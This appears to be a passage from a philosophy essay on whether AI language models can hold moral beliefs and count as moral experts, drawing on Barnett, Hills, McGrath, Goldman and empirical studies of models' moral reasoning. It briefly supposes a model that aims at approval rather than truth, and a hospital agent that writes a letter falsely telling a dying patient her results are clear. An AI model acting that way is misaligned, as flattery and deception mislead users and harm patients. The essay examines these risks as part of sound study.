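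Philosophers often defend views without believing them. In "Philosophy Without Belief" (2019), Zach Barnett argues that they often should. Competent philosophers disagree about almost everything, so a philosopher who takes that disagreement seriously will often be unable to believe her own theory. She can still defend it sincerely if she is inclined to think it true when she sets the disagreement aside. Barnett compares her to a member of a logic team that decides its answers by vote. If her teammates got a different answer, she may well doubt her own, but the vote works best if each member votes for the answer her own reasoning supports. Alexandra Plakias's "Publishing Without Belief" (2019) defends publishing arguments whose conclusions the author doesn't believe.

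In these cases the expertise is the philosopher's own, and the cases carry over to models more easily than Stella or Sebastian does. A good argument about the waiver is equally good whoever produced it, and a reader can check it. But a reader who relies on the argument doesn't need the writer's authority. A daughter who asks a model whether she may keep a prognosis from her mother might only want an answer. If she takes the model's word for it, the quality of the arguments it could have given doesn't protect her from a wrong answer.

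### What belief does for an expert

We normally want experts to believe what they tell us because of how belief affects what they say and do. An expert who believes her verdict will probably give the same one tomorrow, apply it to the next case, and reconsider it if someone finds a mistake. She gives the verdict because she thinks it is true, and she acts on it herself. The table addresses whether a model could do these things with belief\*, Schwitzgebel's behavioural and cognitive side of belief, or with Chalmers's quasi-belief, which requires only that the model's behaviour can be interpreted as believing.

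| Job | Would belief\* do it? | Would quasi-belief do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | Yes, since stability is one of its conditions | Partly, since an interpretation can tolerate a good deal of inconsistency around a steady core |
| Extension to new cases | Yes, where the verdict plainly follows from what the model believes\*, as with the half-truth, but not where the case needs fresh weighing | Yes, if the ascribed belief predicts the model's verdicts on new cases |
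| Response to evidence | Not necessarily, because a model may change its verdict when evidence arrives but doesn't have to | Mostly, because an interpreter looks for a rational system, and a verdict that no argument could move looks more like a recited rule |
| Sincerity | Enough for someone who wants to know that the model would tell others the same, but perhaps not for someone who wants to know that it means it | Only if the model is best interpreted as aiming at truth and not at approval |
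| Guidance of its own conduct | Not without a further condition about conduct | Yes, because the interpretation has to cover what the model does as well as what it says |

Someone seeking advice mainly needs the first three jobs done, and belief\* plus a willingness to reconsider would be enough for those. An agent that writes to patients also has to act on its verdicts. Quasi-belief is the more demanding standard in that case, because an agent could believe\* that the letter is wrong and still write it.

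None of the jobs obviously requires consciousness, except perhaps sincerity. We care about sincerity in people largely because they have interests of their own and may lie to serve them. Stella isn't sincere in the ordinary sense when she teaches evolution, but her pupils can rely on her because she tells them what the evidence supports. Some other guarantee could therefore replace sincerity. For a model, that guarantee would have to be testing, especially of whether it gives the true answer when the user or the company that runs the service wouldn't welcome it.

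### Whether the verdicts extend to new cases

Goldman requires an expert to handle new questions. The same requirement underlies a distinction that Julia Haas and colleagues draw in a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for testing models. *Moral performance* means producing morally appropriate answers, and *moral competence* means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that people who speak of models' "moral expertise" presume a capacity that nobody yet has a test for. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

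Competence in this sense is different from belief. A bigot believes his verdicts but bases them on the wrong things, while a simple program could in principle base its verdicts on the right things without believing anything. Competence is probably the better thing to look for in an adviser, because it gives a reason to expect good answers in untested cases.

One obstacle to testing it is what the roadmap calls the *facsimile problem*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues therefore want cases that a model can't have read about, such as an unusual one in which artificial insemination complicates family relationships. They also want researchers to vary both relevant and irrelevant details of each case. In the diagnosis example,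 the verdict should depend on whether the patient had asked not to know, but not on the day of the appointment.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes questioning the steps of the model's argument. If the model's argument is that the lie was wrong because the patient needed the truth to choose her treatment, one might ask whether the lie would have been acceptable if no treatment existed. Imitated reasoning should fail when someone challenges its individual steps. However, the same paper grants that good moral reasoning is hard to distinguish from skilful justification, and a model could defend a verdict well without having reached it for the reasons it gives. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the worry as imitation without stable underlying commitments, which reintroduces a requirement rather like belief.

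Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran the most direct test of how models cope with unfamiliar cases. They gave six models and a group of lay people 12 moral stories from earlier research. The respondents had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other lay people then compared pairs of answers without the researchers telling them what a good answer was. From these comparisons, Kilov and colleagues gave each respondent *i* a score βᵢ such that

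P(raters prefer *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)),

with the lay answers set at zero.

The models did at least as well as the lay people on all five tasks. GPT-4o did best at picking out relevant features, with a score of 0.33, which means raters would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 58% of the time. The researchers made the comparison harder for the models by choosing the best of four to six lay answers to each story.

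Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new stories for a second experiment, removing morally loaded words and burying the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for finding the relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer only 41% of the time, compared with 53% in the first experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did worse than the lay people on this task, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as them. No model differed significantly from the lay people on giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

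This suggests that some of the models depended on the storyteller to point out what mattered. In the diagnosis example, the word "lie" already gives the model part of the answer. In a harder test, the model would get three pages of ward notes, mostly about parking, staffing and a delayed lunch, with the doctor's reassuring remark in one place and the scan result in another, and would have to say whether anything needs attention. But the second experiment used new stories with more clutter and more neutral language, and most of its raters lived in Britain rather than North America, so we can't tell which change hurt the models. To isolate the effect of clutter, researchers would have to add it to the original stories and keep everything else fixed.

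Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and they did no better than the lay people on any task. Perhaps they have no special skill at cases like these, or perhaps lay raters can't recognise it. In the 2026 version of the paper, Kilov and colleagues report that an average of 72% of raters in the first experiment sided with the majority on each comparison. With 8 to 12 raters per comparison, random choices would produce average majorities of 61 to 64%, so the raters agreed only somewhat more than chance would predict. If the philosophers are experts, the test doesn't detect their expertise, so it can't show that a model lacks expertise either.

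The six models are now old. When Zhu and Lazar asked newer ones to list what a good analysis should cover, the models raised many points that philosophers had missed. In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. Deception or manipulation came up 185 times among the points that only models made and 23 times among those that only philosophers made. But GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique and had by far the highest ratio of the 11 models, so it may have favoured its own wording. The cases were also written as dilemmas, which made the difficulty obvious. Zhu and Lazar say a model could do well on them and still fail where it has to identify what matters without that help.

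In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found that the vast majority used scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features, which leaves untested whether models can identify those features themselves.

The strongest claims of moral expertise rest on what people think of the advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with Kwame Anthony Appiah's newspaper columns. According to Scientific American, 900 evaluators rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the two scored about equally only on nuance.

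In Goldman's terms, this is evidence of a reputation for expertise, and the paper's title qualifies its claim with the word "perceived". Reputation also depends on things other than expertise, an objection that *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes to a similar earlier study. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. A model's reputation could therefore fall when people learn that it is an AI, even if its advice stays the same. Kilov and colleagues' scores are also lay opinions, although their raters judged particular skills.

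### Understanding and commitment

Taking someone's word about right and wrong can seem like a failure to think, even though it is normal to do so about a bus timetable. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking the matter through. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks *moral understanding*, a grasp of why it is wrong, which Hills thinks people need in order to do the right thing for the right reasons.

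Someone with moral understanding can follow an explanation of why an act is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. Eleanor can do little of this, so if the meat came from an animal that had died of old age, she would have to ask her friend again.

Hills's argument is mainly about the person who takes advice, and Eleanor's friend may understand the matter very well. But it also suggests that a moral expert should be able to explain its verdicts, since an expert who could only announce them would leave everyone in Eleanor's position. The same condition applies outside ethics, since experts in any field usually understand how and why its claims are accepted, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018) points out.

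Hills lists the abilities without mentioning what it is like to understand something, and researchers can test a model for each one. A strong model can explain why the doctor's lie was wrong and work out for itself that the half-truth was wrong too. A critic may answer that these abilities are only signs of understanding, which also requires believing that the lie was wrong. That would reopen the dispute about belief, but the critic would then need to say what an adviser with all the abilities and no belief would get wrong.

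A good adviser can also make deference unnecessary by explaining its reasons. If the model explains that the patient needed the truth to decide how to spend her remaining time, the user can judge that reason and come to understand why the lie was wrong. It then matters very little whether the model believed its own explanation. But the user may not notice a reason that the model left out, so it matters a lot whether models can find the relevant features of a messy situation.

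Sarah McGrath raises a different problem in "Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism" (2011). We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the next day's weather, but we have no similar independent check on someone's moral verdicts. We have to use our own moral opinions to score a moral adviser's past verdicts, much as a scientist judges a colleague partly by whether they agree. Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls this direct calibration. Goldman's novice, by contrast, has no opinions on the subject that she is prepared to rely on. She judges experts by indirect evidence, as she might check an eyewitness by finding out whether he was really at the scene or having his eyesight tested.

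This works reasonably well for clear cases, since a model that excused the doctor's lie would rightly lose our trust. It works badly for disputed cases, where a wise adviser and a foolish one might both disagree with us. But McGrath's problem applies equally to human ethicists, and it would remain even if we could prove that the model believed all its verdicts.

McGrath had also argued, in "Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise" (2008), that our controversial moral beliefs aren't knowledge. If someone else denies what we believe, and we have no more reason to think that she is mistaken than that we are, we don't know it. On this view, if equally careful people disagree about how much the waiver covers, nobody knows. An ethicist could still be very useful on such a question by setting out the considerations and showing what each answer implies, and she might do this better if she had no settled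 belief. A model with a settled belief about the lie but not about the waiver would then be in much the same position as a careful ethicist.

Commitment is a stronger requirement than understanding. We usually still call people experts when they fail to follow their own advice, though someone who explains well why lying to patients is wrong, but doesn't care whether anyone does it, may not seem much of a moral authority. When Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors in a study published in 2014, 60% of the ethicists said that eating the meat of mammals was morally bad. The ethicists didn't abstain significantly more than the other professors, and 37% of them had eaten some at their last evening meal, but this doesn't make their arguments about meat any worse.

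Commitment is desirable in an adviser but probably not essential. The person who receives the advice decides whether to follow it, and she can supply the concern for the patient that the adviser lacks. An ethicist who neglects her own advice may still be worth consulting. But when the hospital's agent writes to patients itself, no one else decides whether to act on its verdict, so an agent that ignores its own verdict will send a dying woman a letter saying that her results are clear.
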